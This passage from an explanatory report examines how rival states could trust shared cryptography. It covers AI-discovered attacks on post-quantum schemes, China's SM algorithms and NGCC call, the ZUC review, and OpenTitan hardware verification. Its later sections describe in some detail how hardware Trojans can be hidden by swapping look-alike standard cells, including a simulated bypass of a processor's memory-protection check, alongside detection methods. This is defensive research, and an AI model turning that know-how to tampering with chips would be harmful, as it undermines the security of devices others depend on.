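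Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen a draft, called the result remarkable but criticised Anthropic for letting fear spread unchecked. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that he asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public. A rival government would have been in a worse position than the public, because it would have had to consider whether Washington already knew the answer.

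Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. It said that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a significant threat. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to its recommended algorithms. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it also advised isolating and monitoring any system that they could not fix immediately.

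The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Both statements can be true if the discoveries affect only some systems or still take substantial resources to exploit, but the agencies did not say which is the case.

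A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not name the companies involved. On 3 December the Associated Press reported that eight technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had backed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give details, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

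As of 3 December, nobody had publicly identified the affected algorithms. The government's remedy was to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which suggests but does not confirm that the problem lies in older public-key cryptography. Outsiders cannot test this discovery as they can the HAWK attack, so they must rely on the word of the NSA, which had the most to gain from keeping quiet about Dual EC.

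### Who has the strongest analysts?

A competition can reassure its participants only if the public attackers are roughly as capable as anyone attacking in secret. The NSA has always made that doubtful. Now a few American companies also have AI models that can outdo years of published work, and not everyone has equal access to them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that access to Mythos was limited to vetted organisations, and outsiders needed Anthropic's permission to use the models behind the November papers.

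The US government is also the only government that Anthropic named among those it briefed in advance, both in July and in November. Two weeks' notice is of little use when nobody can run the attack, but it would be very useful if the attack could forge a verification device's signatures. The notice could also last much longer, since the company and the government decide when it ends.

Dual EC gave the NSA an advantage through a secret number that somebody had to generate and plant. A state with a lead in AI could gain a similar advantage without planting anything. Its reviewers could find an honest mistake in another team's design, keep quiet and vote for the design. Asking the designers to explain their constants would not reveal the flaw, because they would have nothing to hide. The advantage would probably be temporary, as the other side might later find the same flaw with its own models.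 But a device might stay in a data centre for years, and a state could do much of its cheating in the meantime.

The opposing case is serious. Anthropic published the HAWK attack with working code and published the November papers with machine-checkable proofs. Cryptographers in Beijing can verify these results without trusting the company. The HAWK attack also drew on published work by researchers in Europe, and $100,000 is a trivial sum for a government.

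Nor are unreleased models always necessary. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices, which its author found in July in a conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. It is not an attack on standard learning with errors, because it needs far more input data than the known conversions between the two problems supply. Still, one person with a chatbot had produced new theory in the same area months before Anthropic's release. (OpenAI is also American, so a foreign government could not count on keeping that access.)

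Outsiders can check the results a company publishes, but not how much it has held back. Anthropic said it was releasing the "most impactful" full papers and proofs, which implies there were others. Failed attacks matter too, because when a company says nothing about a cipher, outsiders cannot tell whether its model failed to break it after a serious attempt, broke it, or was never used to attack it. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer and CIRG member, argued in an opinion article on 20 November that AI companies should give academics access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and should publish unsuccessful attempts too. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* summarises his proposal.

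Peikert had academics in mind, but the proposal applies more strongly to rival states. If only one side's reviewers could run the strongest models against the finalists, the other side would have good reason to reject whatever won. Equal access would be hard to arrange, because the US government might see it as handing a powerful code-breaking tool to an adversary. The two sides could limit this problem by running the models on shared premises, using them only against the submitted designs, and sharing every result.

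States could also depend less on new mathematics. A verification device might sign its logs only a few times an hour, so it could use SLH-DSA despite its large signatures. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and none of these attacks affects it. The device could also add a second signature from a family of algorithms that the other side chose, much as Ant Group's Tongsuo pairs NIST's algorithm with China's.

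## China's SM algorithms and its open call for successors

China had no accepted entry in the AES competition and did not make the winner its national cipher. Its government instead had Chinese cryptographers write a full set of algorithms, and Chinese rules now steer utilities, financial firms and public bodies towards them. The set is called ShangMi, meaning commercial cryptography, which is why most of the names begin with SM. For years a closed group wrote these algorithms and outsiders saw only the result, much as with the NSA's own designs. Then China had to persuade the foreign companies behind the 4G standard to accept one of them, ZUC. Since 2025 it has been inviting cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements for the set.

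### Five algorithms and their Western counterparts

SM4 is a block cipher, like AES. It encrypts 128 bits at a time in 32 rounds, always with a 128-bit key. SM3 is a hash function that produces a 256-bit fingerprint, like SHA-256, the most common member of the NSA's SHA-2 family. ZUC is a stream cipher, which turns a key and a starting value into a long run of random-looking bits that the sender combines with the message. It most closely resembles SNOW 3G, a European cipher that mobile networks use.

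SM2 uses an elliptic curve to sign data, agree on keys and encrypt. Most Western products use ECDSA to sign and ECDH to agree on keys. Yuchen Wang of Ant Group points out that SM2 resists key substitution, in which an attacker constructs a new public key that fits somebody else's signature on a message and can then claim to have signed it. ECDSA does not prevent this. The difference could matter if a Prover wanted to pass off one verification device's log as another's.

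SM9 lets a person's name or email address serve as their public key, so nobody needs a certificate to show whose key it is. Dan Boneh, now a member of the review group CIRG, and Matthew Franklin published the best-known Western scheme of this kind in 2001. But SM9 requires a central authority to calculate every user's private key, and that authority could read users' messages or sign in their names. This makes SM9 a poor choice for a device that two rivals share.

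The dates in the table come from *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a set of slides from the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS), which runs China's new call.

| Algorithm | Type | Closest Western counterpart | Chinese industry standard | Chinese national standard | ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZUC | Stream cipher | SNOW 3G | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
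| SM4 | Block cipher | AES | 2012 | 2016 | 2021 |
| SM2 | Elliptic-curve signatures, key exchange and encryption | ECDSA and ECDH | 2012 | 2016 | 2018, for signatures |
| SM3 | Hash function | SHA-256 | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 |
| SM9 | Identity-based signatures, encryption and key exchange | Boneh–Franklin encryption | 2016 | 2020 | 2018 for signatures, 2021 for the rest |

The State Cryptography Administration issues the industry standards, and a separate agency can promote the mature ones to national standards. Unusually, ISO standardized SM9's signature scheme two years before China made it a national standard.

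### Secret first, published later

The SM4 cipher began as part of WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to support WAPI, but it kept the cipher secret. Foreign manufacturers would have had to obtain it through a small group of approved Chinese companies. The US government objected, and in 2004 China shelved the requirement. China published the cipher in January 2006, while asking ISO to adopt WAPI. ISO's national bodies preferred a rival standard that used AES.

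The published description of SM4 did not explain its design. In 2007 an international group that included Jintai Ding found that SM4's substitution table comes from the same kind of formula as Rijndael's, which made a trapdoor in the table less likely. A year later Whitfield Diffie, who had once objected to the short DES key, helped translate the specification into English. Outsiders could study SM4, but it had no rival entrants whose designers wanted to find flaws in it.

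China published SM2 and SM3 in 2010. SM3's designer, Wang Xiaoyun, was unusually well qualified, having led the team that produced the first public MD5 collisions in 2004, but no public contest tested the algorithm before its publication. China has never published SM1, an older block cipher that it supplies only inside approved chips. A foreign government that had to rely on SM1 would be unable to examine it, just as American academics could not examine SKIPJACK.

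The United States did the same when the NSA designed hash functions and elliptic curves without explaining its choices. Each government produced standards that its own side could accept but that the other side had little reason to trust.

### What Chinese law requires

Regulations from 1999 treated even commercial cryptography as a state secret. The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since January 2020, keeps that status only for "core" and "ordinary" cryptography, which protect information up to the levels of top secret and secret respectively. Commercial cryptography protects everything else, and any citizen or organisation may use it. The SM algorithms are commercial cryptography, and the winners of China's new call will be too.

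This division rules out the kind of reassurance that the NSA gave when it approved AES for classified material. Chinese law keeps state secrets behind separate, unpublished algorithms, so China's use of SM4 is weak evidence that its own code-breakers consider SM4 strong enough. (They may well do. Outsiders just have no way to tell.)

The law also obliges operators of critical infrastructure to use commercial cryptography wherever other rules require it. On 20 November 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a draft standard that sets technical and management requirements for these operators, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The draft covers communications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, online government and the defence industry. If large AI data centres came under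 such rules, China might want its own algorithms in any device it agreed to install there.

### ZUC and the 4G standard

Around 2009 China asked 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile-phone standards, to add a Chinese algorithm to 4G. The standard already had two options, SNOW 3G and AES, but China wanted its networks to be able to use a domestic design. Foreign manufacturers would have to build the new cipher into equipment for the Chinese market and wanted evidence that it was sound. 3GPP could also reject the proposal.

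ZUC's evaluation began in private. A European expert group that vets cryptography for phone standards examined the algorithm first, and two teams of academics then reviewed it under contract. One team consisted of Vincent Rijmen, who had co-designed the cipher that became AES; Lars Knudsen, who had co-designed Serpent; and Bart Preneel, who would later review NIST's handling of Dual EC. In the summer of 2010 the algorithm became public, and anyone could try to break it.

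Within months, at a conference in December 2010, Hongjun Wu and colleagues in Singapore showed that ZUC lost information while starting up. Before it encrypts anything, ZUC mixes the secret key with a public starting value that changes with every message. Different starting values should produce different streams, but in this version two of them sometimes produced the same one.

The fault lay in one small step. ZUC combined two 31-bit numbers by comparing them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. The rules did not allow a result of zero, so ZUC replaced it with the largest possible number. The same thing happens with three-bit numbers, where the largest is 7. Suppose one of the two inputs is 5, or 101 in binary:

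- If the other input is also 5, all the bits match. The result is 000, which the rule replaces with 7.
- If the other input is 2, or 010, all the bits differ. The result is 111, which is already 7.

After this step, the cipher is in the same state whether it started from 5 or 2. In the full version, an attacker could look for pairs of starting values that led to the same state and therefore the same stream. When two messages are encrypted with the same stream, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to cancel it out, leaving only a mixture of the messages. Wu's group also showed how to recover the key from such a pair of starting values with far less work than trying all 2^128 possibilities.

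The designers fixed this by adding the numbers instead, wrapping around at the largest value. In the three-bit version, 5 + 5 = 10, which becomes 3, while 2 + 5 stays at 7. Different inputs now always give different results. Wu's group had suggested a fix of this kind.

Four French researchers found a separate problem in the companion algorithm that uses ZUC to detect tampering. Given one message and its valid authentication tag, an attacker had an even chance of predicting the tag for a related message, when the chance should have been about one in four billion. The designers changed that algorithm too and published revised versions in January 2011. After a second public review, 3GPP approved the result that September.

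ZUC had no competitors, but in one respect its review was closer to what two rival states would need than anything NIST has run, because the designers came from one side and most of the people they had to satisfy came from the other. The expert reviewers let through a flaw that outsiders found within months, which is a good argument against relying on a hand-picked panel, however distinguished. China lost nothing by accepting a correction from abroad, and it gained a better cipher and a place in the standard.

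The stakes for the foreigners were low, however, because a network outside China can keep using SNOW 3G or AES and never switch ZUC on. A state that connects a rival's verification device to its AI chips cannot avoid the device's algorithms in this way, and would presumably want them exposed to a longer period of public attacks.

ISO added the SM algorithms to its standards between 2018 and 2021, not long after rejecting Simon and Speck. Tomer Ashur noticed that the Chinese delegates were cooperative. They also had an easier case to make for SM4, because cryptographers had been able to study it for more than a decade.

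### A national contest in 2018

China first held a public competition at home, the National Cryptographic Algorithm Design Competition, which opened in 2018 with one track for block ciphers and another for public-key algorithms. The organisers encouraged post-quantum designs in the public-key track. In Yuchen Wang's list of that track's winners, first prizes went to LAC's encryption scheme and the two Aigis designs, one for encryption and one for signatures. Second prizes went to SIAKE, Scloud, AKCN and LAC's key exchange.

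Some of the same researchers, including LAC's team and AKCN co-designer Yunlei Zhao, were also competing at NIST. A prize did not guarantee security, since the prizewinning scheme SIAKE relied on the same kind of isogeny problem as the broken scheme SIKE.

The Aigis designs closely resembled Kyber and Dilithium. In the smallest versions, the two parties send a total of 1,344 bytes with Aigis and 1,568 with Kyber, and Aigis is between 1.01 and 1.36 times as fast, depending on the operation. If China had wanted only a slightly improved Kyber of its own, it could have standardised Aigis years ago. Instead, it started again in February 2025 with a call open to the whole world.

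### The rules of NGCC

The new process, the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC), is mainly a response to quantum computers. A large quantum computer would break both SM2 and RSA, according to the documentation of GMSM, an open-source library of SM algorithms. It would break SM9 in the same way. China is still maintaining the old algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Technology SM9* records a consultation on part of the SM9 standard from July to September 2026.

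ICCS launched NGCC on 5 February 2025 and asked for comments on its draft criteria. A day later Guilin Wang, a researcher with no connection to ICCS, shared the news on NIST's mailing list in *China has just released Announcement on Launching the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms* (2025). ICCS's announcement invited public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers from anywhere in the world and encouraged international teams. One subscriber thought Wang's message inappropriate after all the work NIST had done, but he apologised when others disagreed.

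The formal call for public-key algorithms and hash functions followed on 9 October 2025. It set a deadline of 30 June 2026, but the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS) specified that from 1 May entrants could only update designs they had already submitted. Entrants also had to mail a printed copy to an office in Beijing. As of March 2026, ICCS was not yet accepting block ciphers.

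NIST likewise consulted on its criteria before its main post-quantum call, through its *Request for Comments on Submission Requirements and Evaluation Criteria*. Many of the other rules are similar.

| | NGCC | NIST's main post-quantum call |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | ICCS, under China's cryptography standards committee | NIST |
| Algorithms sought | Public-key algorithms and hash functions, with block ciphers planned | Public-key encryption, KEMs and signatures |
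| Time to enter a new design after the formal call | Just under 7 months | About 11 months |
| Changes to an entry after that | Allowed for two months | Only at set times during the evaluation |
| Who evaluates | An expert group that ICCS set up | NIST's own team, which according to Bernstein included NSA staff |
| Public comments | ICCS promises mailing lists for public review | NIST posts all relevant comments in full |
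| Published reasons | A status report after each round | A status report after each round |
| Number of winners | ICCS decides during the process | NIST decided during the process |
| Changes to winners | ICCS reserves the right to modify them | NIST made changes when it turned Kyber into ML-KEM |

NIST said in its call that it would check packages submitted two months early for missing parts, leaving teams time to repair them. Each team also had to describe the computer behind its speed estimates in enough detail for others to verify them. NIST required test values so that outsiders who rewrote the software could check that their version produced the right answers. These requirements are tedious to follow, but they let critics start work without the designers' help.

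### Questions from outside

John Mattsson replied to Guilin Wang by asking whether NGCC would have public discussion lists, recorded workshops, public evaluation reports and public comment on every specification. A foreign cryptographer would want to know this before spending months on an entry. Mattsson later asked whether ICCS would publish the comments it received, adding that he typically comments only in public. Wang could only refer people to ICCS's official addresses.

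The March 2026 slides partly answer the question, since they promise mailing lists and status reports, but they do not name the members of the expert group. This omission is serious for a rival government, which cannot judge the group's independence without knowing who is in it.

Mattsson also complained that the draft criteria measured an attack only by the time it takes and ignored the memory it needs, an issue that had caused the long argument over Kyber-512. He wanted ICCS to choose a more realistic measure at the start. He also suggested that it ask for software whose running time does not depend on the key, which would prevent the timing attacks that NIST had misjudged in the AES competition. ICCS published feedback with its final criteria in October, so it responded to at least some of the comments.

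The draft required hash functions to have twice as many bits of security against preimage attacks, which find a file to match a given fingerprint, as against collisions. Mattsson also objected to this, writing that NIST had required the same in its own hash competition and that people now saw it as a mistake.

The history of that rule shows why ICCS's right to modify winners matters. NIST's hash competition ended in 2012 with the choice of Keccak, whose design team included Joan Daemen, a designer of Rijndael. The next year NIST proposed to drop the extra preimage security to make Keccak faster. Keccak's designers defended the idea, but the Snowden documents had just appeared, many people suspected sabotage, and NIST gave up the plan. A sponsor can thus lose trust over a technically reasonable change. ICCS mentions its right to modify the winners and their implementations only in the Chinese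 text of its slides, not in the English beside it, perhaps simply because the translation was hasty. Two states could avoid the problem by requiring a new round of public attack after any change.

### Who entered?

NIST named its 69 first-round candidates on 20 December 2017, about three weeks after its deadline. By early December 2026, five months after NGCC's deadline, neither a list of its candidates nor the name of any foreign entrant was widely known, although ICCS may have posted them on its own website. The invitation was "open to the world", but without the names it is unclear whether anyone outside China entered.

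Two recent signature schemes suggest what the submissions might look like, though neither is a confirmed entry. *SM4th and uBlockith* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) builds one from SM4 and the other from uBlock, a prize-winning cipher of the 2018 contest. Both belong to the same family as FAEST, a candidate in NIST's signature call. In FAEST, the signer proves that they know an AES key without revealing it. The new schemes keep this overall method but replace AES, the component that people distrust, with a Chinese cipher. Two states that could not agree on a cipher might still share the rest of a design in this way.

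The other is a hash function by a team of Chinese researchers and two colleagues, one in France and one in the Netherlands, according to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *国科大密码学院在CRYPTO 2026发表两篇研究论文* (2026). It is designed to make each absorbing step impossible to run backwards, giving stronger preimage resistance, which Keccak's type of design can offer only by running more slowly. That would suit the requirement that Mattsson criticised, and the team is the kind of international group that ICCS says it wants.

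### Reasons for a separate process

The first explanation Western commentators give for China's programme is distrust of the United States. The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts*, drawing on a New Scientist article, reports that China may fear back doors for American intelligence and mentions speculation that it wants to plant its own. NIST's Dustin Moody was not surprised by the programme, because China had long distrusted US standards and written its own, as he thought Russia had too. He considered China's selection process more opaque than NIST's.

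The distrust is easy to understand after Dual EC, but if the Chinese government were convinced that ML-KEM contained a trapdoor, it would probably have discouraged Chinese companies from building NIST's algorithms into their products. Nobody quoted in the article offered evidence of Chinese back doors, and one would be hard to hide in a public call with foreign reviewers.

Zhu, Wu and other Chinese engineers give a more ordinary reason in *Research Status, Challenges, and Future Development of Post-Quantum Cryptography*. They describe China as weak in basic theory, late with standards and short of trained people, and they want more domestic innovation and a bigger say in international standards. A contest serves both aims even if its winners are no better than Kyber, because it trains cryptographers and gives foreigners a reason to deal with Chinese institutions.

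The strongest technical reason is variety in the underlying mathematics. In March 2026 Wang Xiaoyun, the designer of SM3, told Reuters that international standards built on algebraic lattices "have some degree of security degradation" and that unstructured lattices basically avoid the problem. *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have concentrated on unstructured designs such as Scloud+.

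That last claim is doubtful. Of the six lattice KEMs in Yuchen Wang's survey of Chinese work, all but Scloud+ use structured lattices, as did all the first-prize winners of 2018. The table compares the data the two parties must send under the smallest version of each design.

| KEM | Mathematics | Public key, bytes | Ciphertext, bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | Structured lattice | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
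| HQC | Error-correcting codes | 2,249 | 4,497 | 6,746 |
| Scloud+ | Unstructured lattice | 7,200 | 5,456 | 12,656 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattice | 9,616 | 9,720 | 19,336 |

Scloud+ sends about a third less data to set up a key than FrodoKEM, which NIST dropped, but still eight times as much as Kyber. That is a heavy load for a busy website, but 12 kilobytes would make little difference to a verification device that sets up a new key a few times a day.

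When Wang Xiaoyun spoke, her argument rested mostly on caution, because nobody had publicly used the structure to build a better attack on Kyber. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November gave her argument more support, although the attack doesn't work against the standards themselves. Other researchers in China are less worried. In March, Jintai Ding's laboratory solved a much-reduced version of Kyber set as a public challenge. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *XJTLU's PQC-X lab cracks Kyber challenge* presents this as evidence that the full standard has an ample security margin. But Ding is not neutral, since Kyber draws on his earlier work, and a failure to break the full version with modest computing power does not rule out a cleverer attack.

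If a Chinese design offered enough of an improvement, Moody said, NIST "could potentially do something about it". Scloud+ already has an unofficial presence abroad, at the IETF. *ECDHE-SCloud+ for TLS 1.3* (2026), a draft proposal for protecting web traffic, pairs it with three elliptic curves, one from Bernstein and two NIST curves that the NSA generated. Conversely, Ant Group's Tongsuo pairs NIST's ML-KEM with the curve from China's SM2.

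The extra choice is taking China more time. Wang Xiaoyun expected national post-quantum standards within about three years, with finance and energy moving first. That timetable looked slow after the NSA's warning of 2 December. *‘Do not ignore this’*, in The Straits Times, quoted experts who thought systems using RSA or elliptic curves might be vulnerable, and SM2 uses elliptic curves. Two days later, Reuters reported, a Chinese security company reminded investors that the country had yet to release its own post-quantum standards.

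### Vietnam's mixture

Smaller countries cannot easily run a contest on this scale, and Vietnam has taken a cheaper approach. On 17 October 2026 its Government Cipher Committee, part of the defence ministry, published three draft national standards. Two are NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the third is HB-PQSign, a hash-based signature scheme designed by Vietnamese cryptographers. According to VietNamNet, the committee posted all three online for criticism from experts, research institutes and companies. It plans to issue a full set of standards by 2027 and to convert every information system critical to national security by 2035.

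Nguyễn Quốc Toàn, who heads the committee's research institute, insisted that a country cannot buy or import core cryptographic technology, even though his organisation had just adopted two foreign algorithms. He was talking about skills, and described four layers that a country must master: designing and proving algorithms, breaking them, building them safely in software and hardware, and testing products against a standard. Vietnam's cryptographers have worked on security proofs for post-quantum algorithms and on their own parameter sets, so they have some basis for deciding which foreign designs to accept.

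Vietnam can do this without NIST's permission or cooperation because the specifications, the attacks and much of the reasoning are public. The hardware is harder to reuse because NIST's competition did not produce a chip design.

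## Open chip designs and the search for hardware Trojans

A government can check its own AES software by comparing outputs with other implementations. The same test proves much less about a chip that somebody else made, because the government doesn't know what else the chip contains. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture, can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows.

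If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second needs about 585 years to try them all. The altered chip will pass every test until the tester happens to try that number. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) recommend such testing because it is cheap, but they expect it to give only limited assurance against a Trojan with a rare trigger. Greater assurance requires looking inside the chip.

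### From source code to finished chip

An open-source chip starts as public text and ends as a sealed object. An attacker could alter it at any of these steps:

1. Engineers describe the circuit in source code that looks much like software. A dishonest contributor could hide a Trojan there, although anyone can search for it if the code is public.
2. A program translates the code into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as turning a 1 into a 0. Somebody who had tampered with the program could add cells that the code never called for.
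3. Another program gives each cell a position and draws the wires. This produces the layout, a file containing the shapes that the factory has to print. Anyone who can edit the file on its way to the factory can change the chip.
4. The factory or a supplier makes masks from the layout. A mask works like a stencil, so a change to one affects every chip printed with it.
5. The factory prints the layers and adds chemical impurities, called dopants, that control how the silicon conducts. Changing only the dopants can make a transistor behave differently while its shape stays the same.
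6. A packaging plant cuts the silicon disc into separate chips and seals each one in a case. A worker there could substitute a different chip or add a second one.

Most companies that design chips don't own a modern factory, so the later steps usually happen at another company's site. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single employee with access to the layout files, or an outsider who broke into the factory's file storage, could carry out the attack by swapping a few cells. The normal production process would then build the altered layout into the chips.

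Publishing the source code lets everyone inspect only the first step. Two states could also check the layout by each running the same translation programs and comparing the results, provided that both trusted the programs and that the programs always produced identical output. They would need evidence about physical objects to check the masks and every later step.

### OpenTitan: what is public and what is not

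OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small chip that checks whether a computer's software is authorised before the computer runs it. A verification device would need something similar to protect its signing key and to show which software it was running. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that the chip was in commercially available Chromebooks, about seven years after starting work on it. By then, more than 275 people had contributed to the code. lowRISC, a British non-profit company, maintains the project with guidance from a board drawn from its member organisations.

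According to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project's licence lets anyone copy, change and manufacture everything in its public repository, including the hardware designs, software and tools. A government could therefore read the code and have its own factory make the chip.

The repository is not enough to build an OpenTitan chip, however. lowRISC tells would-be manufacturers that they also need components and software that chipmakers and factories own and usually keep closed. These include memories, power circuits, vendor-specific software and analogue circuits such as the entropy source. The "fully transparent design" promised in Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) presumably refers to the digital logic, without these parts.

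The entropy source is the most worrying omission for a device that two rivals share. It turns physical noise into the random numbers from which the chip makes its keys. The NSA's Dual EC generator showed how much an attacker gains by predicting such numbers, and a rigged circuit could make them predictable without any suspicious constants in the published code. The two sides could reduce the risk by each supplying an entropy source and mixing the outputs. The keys would then stay unpredictable as long as one source worked properly and the other could not adjust its output in response to the first.

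Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first production OpenTitan chips. In March 2026 Google expected to have them in its data centres later that year, and was also working on a second generation that supports ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The first generation uses the hash-based SLH-DSA to check software at start-up. The main branch of OpenTitan's repository already describes the second generation, so the project keeps the design of the chip now in Chromebooks on a separate branch. Anyone who checked a Chromebook's chip against the latest code would find differences unrelated to tampering, so an agreement would have to name an exact version of the design.

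Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and exercise over 90% of its code and functions. That much testing is good for catching honest mistakes in the design, but it happens before the design reaches the factory, so it can't detect a Trojan added during manufacturing.

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has since tested the finished chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how staff etched and milled away the casing, looked for secrets leaking through side channels, and fired lasers at the circuits to make them malfunction. They assumed a very capable attacker with physical access to the chip, much like a Prover. lowRISC supplied expertise and special test software, and the toolkit is open source, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements or add their own.

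That is an improvement on the AES competition, whose reviewers misjudged how an actual computer would leak a key. However, the institute's account gives favourable general conclusions without listing the weaknesses its staff found, and it doesn't describe any comparison between the chip and its layout. Such a comparison matters because a chip that resists lasers well can still contain a circuit that is not in the published design.

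OpenTitan also had no rival entrants. Many organisations worked together on one design, and none of them stood to gain by showing that it was bad.

### Comparing chips with their layouts

Researchers in Bochum have made the missing comparison on other chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the experiment, which Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues presented in 2023. They had four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), and the layout files for all of them. A smaller number means finer structures and a newer process. (Leading AI chips use much newer processes than any of these.)

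The team could not insert Trojans into finished chips, so one member changed the layout files instead, which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and file. The others did not know what the changes were or where to look. They ground and etched the chips down to the lowest layers, photographed them with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare each standard cell with the file. The picture of the 65 nm chip combined 4,225 images and covered about 571,000 cells.

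They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. Puschner called this grounds for "cautious optimism".

In 24 of the 40 cases, the change replaced one standard cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues report the results for these cases and compare them with the results of a newer method, which they tested on the same images.

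| Chip generation | Cells replaced | Puschner's team: found, missed | False alarms | Dorschel and colleagues: found, missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6, 0 | 136 | 6, 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6, 0 | 6 | 6, 0 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6, 0 | 11 | 6, 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3, 3 | 343 | 6, 0 | 91 |

The newer method missed nothing, but on the 65 nm chip it misclassified bright flaws in the images as parts of the circuit. Dorschel and colleagues suggest combining the two methods because each fails for different reasons.

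Someone has to check each false alarm by eye, so the method suits small devices better. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 33,000 false alarms. When the two parties are states, the Verifier may also mistake a false alarm for cheating, and a Prover who has cheated can dismiss a real Trojan as a speck of dust. On the 28 nm chip, one speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells.

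### Cells that look the same

Puschner's team caught all 24 replacements, but they had not tried to choose pairs of cells that looked alike. Dorschel and colleagues asked what a more careful attacker could do, and whether better microscopes could tell similar cells apart or some cells look the same however good the image is.

They compared cells by their vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples to cancel out dirt and noise in single images. They then laid one type over another and calculated a similarity score, the share of vias that lined up. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the cells cannot be told apart by their vias.

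Only pairs of cells with the same width and different functions were scored, because an attacker can swap these without disturbing neighbouring cells. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs in the 28 nm library (the factory's set of standard cells) scored 1, as did one pair in each of the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. A pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97.

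Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites. An inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged, and at 28 nm some inverters and buffers have identical dots. By Dorschel and colleagues' cell counts, about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip belonged to one of the five pairs, and an attacker could have replaced any of them with its opposite.

To show what this allows, the team designed two versions of Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. A processor normally checks whether a program has permission to read protected memory. Replacing two inverters or buffers with their opposites in the 28 nm version, or three cells in the 65 nm version, made this check always pass, so any program could read the cryptographic keys. The swaps required no new wiring. The team only simulated these chips, and an always-on Trojan would be exposed as soon as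 an ordinary program attempted a forbidden operation. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would require replacing many more cells.

As a remedy, the team told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs, which made the processor only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still use a banned cell from the factory's library, but the swap would be visible because the honest design would no longer contain a cell that looks like it. A contest could require entrants to avoid look-alike cells. The sponsor would need to identify these cells in the chosen factory's library, either from the factory's own files or by photographing a chip made there.

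Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer generations. They had only one library from each generation, so the jump at 28 nm could be partly due to the library they used. If they are right, a verification device that does not need the fastest circuits should use an older process, though an AI chip itself could not.

They also assume a weaker attacker than rival states have to consider. In their model, the layout was free of Trojans when it left the designers, and the attacker can only swap cells from the standard library. They exclude a wholly malicious factory because they see no practical defence against an unlimited attacker. Such a factory could, for example, alter the dopants. Specialised microscopy can reveal some dopant changes, but using it across an entire chip would be expensive and difficult. If one of the two states controlled the factory, photographs of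 the finished chips would not be enough, and the other state would want people watching production.

The Bochum team assumed that the layout file was correct. If someone had inserted a Trojan into the file, the chip would have matched it exactly, and even a perfect comparison between the photographs and the layout would have missed the Trojan. Checking a scanned layout against the original code, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem, therefore matters as much as better microscopes.

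### Attackers against defenders

Another approach is to make the layout hard to tamper with. A Trojan that adds circuitry needs free space on the chip and room for its wires, and it must not slow the chip so much that ordinary tests detect it. Designers can try to leave no spare space, wiring room or timing slack.

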